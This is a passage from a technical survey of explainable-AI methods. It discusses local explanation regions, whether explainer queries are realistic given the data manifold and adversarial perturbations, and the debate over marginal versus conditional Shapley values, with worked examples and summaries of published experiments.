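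An explicit region also discourages readers from applying an explanation too widely. The documentation of Alibi, a software library for explanations, gives an example from sentiment analysis in which LIME may credit the word "not" with a positive effect in one sentence and a negative effect in another. An anchor instead requires "not" together with "bad" for a positive prediction, or with "good" for a negative one. *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), defined coverage as how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour, and precision as how accurate those predictions are. In the Anchors user study, people predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than with linear explanations or none.

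Günther and colleagues prove that anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and become informative only for shallow ones. A rule with 95 percent precision has exceptions, and a deep enough tree can place them at any finite set of inputs. This standard for being informative is demanding, because a user who learns that the model refuses 95 percent of the borrowers a rule covers has still learned something about the odds for another such borrower, even though no individual prediction is certain.

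The method's advantage is also smaller for images. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that Anchors measures the region differently for images, by superimposing pixels from the explained photograph on other pictures and counting how many of the composites fall in the region. These composites look nothing like real photographs, so the share of real photographs in the region is extremely small.

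### Regions where the same features matter

A rule with a constant prediction gives no scores for the features. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, propose to divide the data into regions where the same features matter and to give every input in a region the same scores. They argue that LIME and Shapley values give credit to features that the model doesn't use at the input. Their main example is

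$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. When $x_6$ is negative, the output depends locally only on $x_1$ and $x_2$. Yet the Shapley value of feature 3 is $x_3/4$, because half of the reference records have a positive $x_6$ and the calculation combines them with the input's $x_3$. The Shapley value of feature 1 is $3x_1/4$. If $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_3 = 1$, feature 3 gets 0.25 and feature 1 only 0.15.

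That ranking is reasonable in a comparison with the whole population, but wrong for an applicant who wants to know what affects the output while $x_6$ stays negative. Amoukou and Brunel describe the problem as a failure to ignore irrelevant features, which is a broader criticism than their theorem supports. When features are independent, a feature that the model doesn't use anywhere still gets a Shapley value of exactly zero.

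Their method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), works as follows:

1. Train one predictor on all features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each record, note how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. This gives a list of importances.
3. Cluster the records by these lists, so that records in a group depend on the same features.
4. Average the importances in each group, and give that average to every member.

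R-LOCO assigns a new input to the group whose records are closest. The printed rule compares the total distance to each group, which would favour small groups, so it is presumably meant to use the average distance. R-LOCO needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs and never queries the model on artificial inputs. But it retrains predictors without each feature, so its scores measure how much information the feature adds rather than how the original model responds to it.

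Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on the example above and on two more complicated models that also switch between formulas. They left out the switching features and measured what percentage of the highest-ranked features were active at the input. The table gives the average over 50 runs. LOCO is the global version, which uses one set of scores for all inputs.

| Method | Linear example | Non-linear model | Model with interactions |
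|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, clustering the inputs themselves | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| LOCO | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| Shapley values | 41 | 30 | 44 |

R-LOCO does best when the model consists of a few distinct regions, as all three models do. The results with the true regions suggest that most of its errors come from the clustering. The 41 percent figure for Shapley values is hard to explain, because with the exact values of $3x_1/4$ and $x_3/4$, the two active features should take about 80 percent of the top two places on average. The figure may reflect estimation errors or a different way of counting the features, and the comparison probably overstates the weakness of Shapley values.

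The evidence from real data is weaker. Amoukou and Brunel set the most important features to zero in two public data sets and measured how much worse the predictions became. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California data, it did best for the top three features, while a competing regional method was slightly better for the rest.

The clustering fails on the model $x_2 \cdot \text{sign}(x_1)$, where the effect of $x_2$ reverses when $x_1$ changes sign. The importances are squared errors, so they are the same on both sides and the method can't separate the two regions. Clustering on signed differences as well fixes this example. Even then, everyone in a group gets the same scores, so two applicants with different records can receive identical explanations.

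### Certified trust regions

Another approach keeps an existing explanation and measures how far it extends. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around $x$ in which a surrogate $g$ stays close to the model everywhere:

$$\max\; w \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - |f(z) - g(z)| \ge \theta \;\text{ for all } z \text{ with } |z_i - x_i| \le w.$$

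The threshold $\theta$ is 0.75 in the main experiments. The algorithm samples points in a box and looks for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a larger box; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. One version concentrates its queries around the points where the fit is worst.

The certificate's reliability depends on how well the search finds the worst fit in the region. With $Q$ random queries, the chance of finding a point where the fit is within a chosen margin of the worst is at least $1 - e^{-QF}$, where $F$ is the share of the region in which the fit is that bad. If $F$ is 1 percent, 1,000 queries are almost certain to find such a point. If $F$ is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 0.1 percent chance with the same number of queries.

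Requiring the surrogate to fit everywhere also makes the boxes very small when there are many features. In a synthetic test, the model near the input is in effect the sum of the features, while the explanation gives each a coefficient of 0.75. In a corner of a box with half-width $w$, the errors for all $d$ features add up to $0.25\,dw$, so the largest valid half-width is $1/d$, or 0.01 with 100 features. At a typical random point in this box, many of the errors cancel and the fidelity is about 0.99. The corners therefore keep the box much smaller than it would need to be for most inputs. The box also has a tiny local mass, as does any box that restricts many features at once.

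On real data, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that LIME's explanations usually had larger trust regions than Shapley values. For one record in a credit data set, LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at the input itself but stayed above the threshold over a wider area. The Shapley explanation typically matched the model at the input but became inaccurate at a shorter distance from it. For another record, LIME's fidelity fell below the threshold even at the input, while the Shapley explanation had a trust region. The size of the trust region alone is therefore a poor reason to choose one explanation over another.

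A trust region lets a user apply one explanation to similar cases. On the credit data, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate that this would avoid 80 percent of LIME's queries. They counted a record as covered if its values for the 60 percent of features that LIME ranked highest were inside the region. Explanations of records inside a region shared, on average, 85 percent of their five most important features with the certified explanation, compared with 77 percent for records outside. This difference is modest, so the edge of a trust region doesn't mark a sharp change in the explanation.

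### Comparing several sizes

A user does not have to settle on one region. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between the complexity of the surrogate, its fidelity and the size of the region. For example, the best straight-line fit to $f(z) = z^2$ on an interval of length $\ell$ has a maximum error of $\ell^2/8$, and the best chain of $n$ equal line segments has an error of $\ell^2/(8n^2)$. If the user accepts an error of 0.005, one line covers a length of 0.2 and two segments cover 0.4. Someone who wants a wider region must accept either a larger error or a more complicated explanation.

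Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates in regions of many sizes and comparing them, rather than choosing one size. They trained a neural network on the half-moons data and fitted linear surrogates in circles of different radii around one input. The coefficient of the first feature was positive in the largest circle but negative in smaller ones. The fit improved as the circles shrank, until neither the fit nor the coefficients changed much. A user who saw only one circle could not know that the sign depended on the circle's size.

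Such a sign change could also be due to chance in the sampling. To check this, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, and plotted the average coefficients with their spread. If the spread is small on both sides of the sign change, the model does behave differently at the two scales. The check takes 100,000 queries per radius for a problem with two features, and they note that problems with many features would need larger samples.

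## Why a nearby input can still be unrealistic

Shrinking a region brings the queries closer to the input, but it doesn't make them realistic. Local Attribution's small box, for instance, limits how far each pixel moves and nothing else. A "realistic nearby input" can mean four different things:

| Notion | Meaning | A case that meets it but fails another |
|---|---|---|
| Close | The query differs little from the input by some measure of distance | A borrower with no missed payments becomes one with −0.1 missed payments, which is not permitted |
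| Probable | Inputs like the query occur reasonably often | Another typical borrower has a very different record, so the query is not close |
| On the manifold | The query lies on the surface near which real data lie | If the minimum payment is always 2 percent of the balance, a balance of 10 million dollars with a payment of 200,000 fits the pattern but is very improbable |
| Permitted | The query breaks no known constraint | An image of random pixels uses only valid pixel values, but it is improbable and off the manifold |

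For text, the third notion may not be well defined. Language models represent each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether the space around each token is smooth and fairly flat, as it would be on a manifold. The test often rejected this for several open-source models.

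### Two correlated features

Suppose two features, such as income and credit limit on suitable scales, each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.95. Most of the data then lie in a narrow ellipse around the diagonal. The variances along and across it are

$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) = 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, \qquad \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) = 1 - 0.95 = 0.05,$$

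so the standard deviations are about 1.40 and 0.22. From the mean, a step of length 0.5 along the diagonal covers 0.36 standard deviations, while the same step across it covers 2.2. The first step leads to (0.35, 0.35), where the probability density is 94 percent of its peak. The second leads to (0.35, −0.35), where it is 8 percent.

Both points are only 0.35 standard deviations from the mean in each feature, so looking at one feature at a time can't reveal the difference between them. Distance is also an unreliable guide, because a step of length 2 along the diagonal is four times as long as the step across it but ends where the density is more than four times as high.

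At a correlation of 0.95, the step across is unusual but plausible, since about 8 percent of real records are at least as unusual. At 0.99, it covers 5 standard deviations, and only about four records in a million are as unusual. As the correlation approaches 1, the ellipse narrows to a line, which is the manifold. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) accordingly treat high-variance directions as on-manifold and low-variance directions as off-manifold.

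A low-variance direction can still matter to the prediction. In an example from Haldar and colleagues, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, and only a beak distinguishes the two. A model that responds strongly to an off-manifold direction may therefore be using real information.

In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues argue that a neighbourhood should be both close to the input and faithful to the data distribution. They trained a network to predict frost in Poland from eight weather variables, with frost in only about 1 percent of cases. They then measured how similar each case's integrated gradients attributions were to those of its neighbours, which they made either by adding random noise or by moving the case slightly towards real records. The choice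 of method affected the measured stability, especially for the frost cases. An explainer that adds noise may therefore be least reliable for the rare cases that people most want explained.

### Constraints at any distance

An input can break a constraint no matter how close it is to the original. Suppose a borrower has no missed payments and no bankruptcies, and an explainer adds to each count independent noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. At least one count will be negative in three out of four of the resulting inputs. Halving the noise halves their distance from the original but doesn't change this proportion. With ten such counts at zero, 99.9 percent of the inputs break a constraint.

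A fitted distribution may assign substantial probability to impossible values. If the number of missed payments has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a normal distribution fitted to it puts 31 percent of its probability below zero.

### Whether adversarial perturbations leave the manifold

Images have few explicit constraints beyond the range of pixel values, so most research on them concerns the manifold. Much of this research is on adversarial perturbations. If these small changes move an image off the manifold, a query can look almost identical to a photograph and still be unlike anything in the training data.

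Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images with a known manifold, which they made by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier, allowing each pixel to change by up to 30 percent of its range, and searched for the valid version of the same letter nearest to each adversarial image. The nearest version was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on real handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by a flat surface through the 50 nearest neighbours.

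In a high-dimensional input space, nearly every direction is almost at a right angle to the manifold of realistic inputs. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and the input space has $d$, a random direction, such as added noise, has about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its length along the manifold. With six transformation parameters and 784 pixels, that fraction is 0.09. Even with a 50-dimensional manifold it is only 0.25, which leaves about 97 percent of the length pointing off the manifold, because the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total length.

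*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) includes the comparison with random directions. It estimates the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. The autoencoders for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each learned only two classes. The table converts the paper's average ratios into approximate shares of length.

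| Images | Share along the manifold, random direction | Share along the manifold, adversarial | Part of the effect due to that share | Distance to an on-manifold example, relative to an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.14 | 0.27 | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.18 | 2% | 5.7 times |

Adversarial perturbations mostly point off the manifold, but they do so more than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The last two columns add little independent evidence. If the model is roughly linear over such a short step and the perturbation follows the gradient, a share $s$ along the manifold produces $s^2$ of the effect, and an attack confined to the manifold must go $1/s$ times as far. These formulas predict effects of about 7, 3 and 3 percent and distances of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times, close to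 what the paper reports.

Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found them by changing a generative model's code for an image instead of its pixels. The changes were recognisable, such as an 8 missing its tail. These examples were harder to find than those made by changing pixels, and they usually changed the image more. They were ordinary mistakes and became rarer as the classifier's accuracy on new images improved. More training data had little effect on the success of attacks that changed pixels directly.

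In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the whole set of images that a classifier puts in a class. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90 percent confident of a chosen class. They then measured the number of directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower numbers, but even the best were around 250.

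The starting images already vary in every direction, so the 3,060 partly reflects how little they had to be changed. But most of the images looked like noise, and the network still classified them confidently. A query can therefore be completely unrealistic and still keep the model's original decision, which is how Zhu and colleagues define in-distribution.

Similarly, *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that in models that process both images and text, attacks shift image embeddings towards directions that are rare among unmodified images.

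### How much of the gradient lies along the manifold

The same question applies to explanations based on gradients. The tangent space at $x$ contains the directions in which one can move slightly from $x$ and stay close to the manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the share

$$s = \frac{\lVert P_x \nabla f(x) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert},$$

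where $P_x$ projects a vector onto the tangent space. For one experiment they had a generative model draw all the digits, so that the images lay on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels. They then trained a classifier on them to more than 99 percent accuracy.

A random vector would have a share of about 0.1 along the manifold. The gradient had 0.31, and Gradient × Input had 0.40. After adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them, the gradient's share was 0.68. On all six data sets the gradient did better than chance, and SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did better than the gradient. But a vector with a share of 0.31 along the manifold still has a share of 0.95 off it, and even one with 0.68 along it has 0.73 off it, because the squares of the two shares add up to 1.

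High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier's gradients lie within the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients within the tangent space for almost half the inputs and at right angles to it for almost all the others. In their digit experiment, the share of the gradient within the tangent space rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

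Bordt and colleagues propose that a good attribution must lie along the manifold. The average share of the attribution that did so on CIFAR-10 was 0.43 for Gradient × Input and 0.27 for the gradient. In a user study on CIFAR-10 images, people judged that Gradient × Input highlighted the object better in 217 of 300 comparisons, and that the gradient did in 36. This shows that people find such attributions clearer, but not that the attributions describe the model more accurately. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the model, so they regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient. The beak example casts doubt on whether it is necessary, because a model may depend on a direction in which the data hardly vary.

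Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove that the gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the model is insensitive to small steps off it. For a small amount of normal noise $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the noise at right angles to the tangent space, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx 1 - s^2.$$

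By this formula, when an explainer adds a little noise to one of the digits, the off-manifold part accounts for about 90 percent of the squared change in the standard network's output and 54 percent of that in the adversarially trained network's.

Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness training. With little or none, the networks were more sensitive to steps off the manifold than to steps along it. More training first reduced the off-manifold sensitivity and left the on-manifold sensitivity nearly unchanged. Even more training reduced both, and accuracy fell sharply. The gradients most resembled the structure of real images at the intermediate level, so a more robust model doesn't always have more meaningful gradients.

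More recently, *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) also found that the gradients of a classifier's loss often point off the manifold, as measured against the tangent space of a generative model. A model's behaviour away from the data can change its explanations without changing its decisions on real data, as *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) and *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) both show.

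### Estimating the distance from the data

Outside artificial examples, nobody knows the manifold or the data distribution exactly. An explainer that tries to stay on the manifold has to rely on a second model, and Sarpong and Commey point out that this model also needs validation. The three common ways to estimate how far a query is from the data can each fail badly when there are many features.

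The simplest measure of how realistic an input is is its distance to the nearest training records. In high dimensions, all records are far apart, and a point in the empty centre of the data can appear more realistic than a genuine record. For example, suppose there are 10,000 training records with 1,000 independent standard normal features. A new genuine record is typically about 41 from its nearest neighbour, but the point where every feature is average is only about 29 from its own, although no real record looks like it.

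Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than they have features. This reduces the amount of data needed to find close neighbours, but that amount still grows exponentially with the number of directions. On a 20-dimensional manifold, halving the typical gap between neighbours takes about a million times as much data. Salvatore and colleagues face the same difficulty when they use neighbours to estimate the number of dimensions, and they treat their results as lower bounds. Stutz and colleagues fitted a flat surface through the neighbours, which makes better use of the data but ignores the manifold's curvature.

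Density models learn how probable each region of the input space is. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) examines a failure in which models trained on fairly complex images often assign higher densities to simpler images from other sources, yet never generate such images.

A density model can give simple images a very high density but almost no probability, because probability is density times volume and a region near a thin manifold can have almost no volume. Suppose a model gives simple images one part in $10^{100}$ of its probability, but spreads that probability half as far as it does for ordinary images in 1,000 off-manifold directions. Halving the spread in that many directions multiplies the density by about $10^{301}$, so the density of the simple images is about $10^{201}$ times as high, other things being equal.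 Kamkari and colleagues reduce the problem by combining the density with an estimate of the number of dimensions around the query.

The third estimate is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the difference between an input and its reconstruction. It is useful only if an autoencoder trained on real data reconstructs unrealistic inputs poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this can fail completely. If the data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a linear autoencoder learns to project inputs onto the line through those points, so it also reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly.

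Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in an autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. One image that resembled none of these digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any real training image was 8.47. They searched for this image deliberately, and the problem didn't appear in every training run, so the example doesn't show how often an ordinary query would be misjudged. The autoencoder also compressed each digit to just two numbers, which probably explains why its errors on real digits were so large.

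Reconstruction error can also make real images look unrealistic. In the CIFAR-10 experiment in *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, photographs were on average 7.88 away from their reconstructions, while a typical adversarial perturbation was only about 0.3 long. (The paper also gives a mean squared error that would imply a distance of about 0.55, which is still longer than the perturbation.) An autoencoder this imprecise can't show whether such a small step has left the manifold. It can only suggest which directions lead off the manifold, and those directions are derived from the reconstruction rather than the photograph.

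Bordt and colleagues avoid the problem by training and testing classifiers on images that an autoencoder produced, but this means they study simplified data. They note that the best image generators of this type need codes almost as large as the images. With codes that large, the estimated manifold fills nearly the whole input space, and even random noise appears to lie along it.

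## Whether to query the model on inputs that do not occur

Keeping an explainer's queries realistic requires an estimate of the data distribution, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Realism is worth pursuing only if unrealistic queries do harm, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Their most precise arguments concern Shapley values, where the question is how to fill in the features absent from a set $S$.

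### Marginal and conditional reference data

Let $X$ be a random record from the data. The marginal value function draws the absent features $\bar S$ without regard to the features already known:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The conditional value function draws them only from records that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

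Marginal values are also called interventional or off-manifold, and conditional values are also called observational or on-manifold. The two definitions agree if the features are independent.

Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it doesn't use the second feature at all. Both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the input is $(2, 2)$. With no feature known, the expected output is 0. With $x_1$ known, or both features known, it is 2. The definitions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Under the marginal definition $x_1$ still averages 0. Under the conditional definition it averages $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, because people with a high $x_2$ usually have a high $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can appear gives

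$$\phi_2^{\text{marg}} = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12(1.8-0) + \tfrac12(2-2) = 0.9.$$

The first feature gets the full total of 2 under the marginal definition but 1.1 under the conditional one. The conditional definition gives the other 0.9, almost half of the credit, to a feature that the model never uses.

Marginal values avoid this by querying the model on very unusual records. Among records with $x_1 = 2$, the second feature averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so its value in the hybrid $(2, 0)$ is more than four standard deviations below that average. This does no harm here because the model follows the same formula everywhere, but most models don't.

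### Flexible models in empty regions

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) criticize permutation importance, a method for explaining whole models that relies on the same kind of hybrid. The method shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much worse the predictions become. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

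In the main simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features have a weight of 1, and only the first two are correlated, with a correlation of 0.9. A linear regression trained on 2,000 records ranked the features correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings from the three kinds of model agreed. The error requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is a very common combination.

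A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, and the forest is trained on 200 records in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. Near the data, its predictions depend almost entirely on $x_1$. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree has to reuse an average from some part of the data that may resemble the query in $x_2$ rather than $x_1$, so the forest's predictions there vary with $x_2$. Neural networks fail differently. The predictions of 100 networks trained on data of this kind disagreed much more in the corners than near the data.

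Permutation importance correctly reflects the forest's dependence on $x_2$ in the corners, but it is misleading about the forest's behavior on records that occur and about the process that produced the data.

Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing a feature's replacement values from its distribution given the other features or retraining the model without it. Both methods give correlated features less importance than their weights suggest, because each feature can partly replace the other. In a random forest trained on real data to predict hourly bike rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling.

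Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also argue against querying the model on inputs that do not occur. They find extrapolation errors in all non-trivial importance measures that shuffle feature values without restriction, and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate these errors. One is a conditional measure, and another uses knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones.

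### Models that agree on all real data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, apply the argument to single predictions. Suppose two features are always equal in real data. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ then give the same output for every real record. At $(2,2)$ their marginal Shapley values are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$, while their conditional Shapley values are $(1,1)$ for all three. Frye and colleagues consider the conditional values correct, since nothing in the data distinguishes the models.

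Frye and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit the difference to hide discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of people. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional value stayed about the same. They conclude that the two networks have the same gender bias and that marginal values conceal it.

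The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A marginal value of zero is accurate for the second network, which now barely responds to the entry for sex. The network may still disadvantage women through correlated features, but the 98.5 percent agreement doesn't establish this, because the entry for sex may have decided few predictions in the first place. Comparing each network's predictions for men and women would answer the question without Shapley values.

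Their test on outliers is stronger evidence. Each artificial record has 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value of either 0 or 1. In the 1 percent of records that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every record correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, and two thirds failed at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

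The hybrids explain much of this, because the marginal calculation mixes records of zeros with records of ones and so creates records that look like outliers. Even so, it would give the right ranking for an ideal detector, which flags any record whose readings don't all match. If an outlier has five ones, those five features get all the credit when it is compared with a record of zeros, and the other fifteen get it all when the comparison is with a record of ones. On average, each of the five would get a tenth of the credit and each of the fifteen a thirtieth. The failures must come from noise and from how the real detector scores strange hybrids, as Frye and colleagues suspected.

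They also show that, when a model is good, conditional values measure how informative a feature is about the outcome, whether or not the model uses it. On survey data about drug use, they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten.

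### What the function computes

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think this is the wrong thing to measure. They rely on the distinction in causal theory between observing a variable's value and setting it. Someone who observes a high credit limit can infer a high income, but typing a high credit limit into the bank's program changes nothing else.

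Janzing and colleagues therefore separate the applicant's real income from the number that the program receives. Real features may cause one another, but the numbers only cause the output. If one sets the inputs in $S$ and leaves the others alone, the others keep their ordinary joint distribution, and the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

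which is the marginal value function. On this view an unrealistic query is a legitimate experiment on the program. The program returns an output for it, and that output is a fact about the function it computes.

The usual account of SHAP follows Lundberg and Lee, who defined its values by conditional expectations and used marginal expectations as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations are the correct choice, and that researchers make SHAP worse when they replace them with better estimates of the conditional expectations.

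Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make the same case with axioms in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. Conditional values violate this axiom. Shapley's theorem includes a similar rule, but it applies to $v$, not to the model $f$. In the worked example, learning $x_2$ raises $v$ from 0 to 1.8, so feature 2 is not a dummy under the theorem's rule, although $f$ ignores it. An auditor who sees a score of 0.9 for a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi also show the problem on real data from 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model that used three of the ten features, and the conditional values for the other seven were not zero.

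Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If no other record has exactly the same blood pressure, conditioning on blood pressure leaves only the patient whose prediction is being explained. When this is true of every feature, whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar records avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the records have to be.

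The further claim that conditional values violate linearity is less convincing. In the example given, each function is explained using only the features it contains. If both features are included in every explanation, the scores for the sum of the two functions equal the sum of their separate scores.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which fills absent features from a single baseline $x'$, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies the Dummy axiom, linearity, symmetry, independence from units of measurement, and a rule that if a model's output increases with a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its score. The baseline can also be chosen to suit the reader's question. If the baseline has the same age as a refused applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. *Explaining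 Risks* (2025) adopted Baseline Shapley for financial models because it preserves these axioms.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose of the explanation. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a refused applicant who wants to know why this particular model rejected them. A biologist who uses a model only to learn which genes matter should get conditional values, which are "true to the data".

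For the first case they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They set each applicant's ten highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal values than by conditional values. For the second case they used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to pick one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

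A biologist can get a similar benefit by changing the model. With an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight among correlated features, marginal values did about as well as conditional values did with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on four features, excluding body mass index, to predict death within five years. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit under the conditional definition, and the other features' scores shrank. So conditional scores depend partly on which unused features the analyst includes in the explanation.

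Much of the experimental evidence in this dispute is circular. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal value, so marginal values were certain to do better in the loan test. Janzing and colleagues ran simulations in which marginal values had smaller errors, but they defined the correct answer for a linear model as $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which is the marginal value. Frye and colleagues measured how well $v(S)$ predicts the model's full output from the known features, and reported an error of 0.0121 for their better conditional method on handwritten digits, compared with 0.0448 for marginal values. But the conditional expectation is by definition the best such predictor. Only the outlier and gene experiments test both kinds of value against a standard independent of their definitions, and both experiments concern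 the data as much as the model.

A third position applies causal reasoning to the real features instead of the program's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for the fact that changing one feature in the world may change another, and splits a feature's total effect into a direct and an indirect part. In the worked example, suppose the second feature causes the first. Raising $x_2$ to 2 then raises $x_1$ to 1.8 on average, the scores are 1.1 and 0.9, and the second feature's 0.9 is entirely indirect. If the first feature causes the second, or a third factor causes both, the scores are 2 and 0. The data can't distinguish these cases, so the user has to know the causal structure. The subtitle of *cc-Shapley* (2026) also states that measuring feature importance "Needs Causal Context".

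### Weighting outputs by their probability

Two methods try to keep the advantages of both definitions. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, start from the fact that both marginal and conditional values can change when someone alters the model only on unlikely inputs. Marginal values change even if the altered inputs are unrealistic. Conditional values are unaffected by changes where the data density is zero, but they can be affected where it is merely low, because if the known values $x_S$ are rare, every record that shares them is rare too.

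They require that if two models satisfy $|f_1(z) - f_2(z)|\,p(z) \le \epsilon$ at every input $z$, where $p$ is the data density, their value functions differ by at most a constant times $\epsilon$. Together with versions of the usual axioms that refer to both $f$ and $p$, this leaves only the joint baseline value function:

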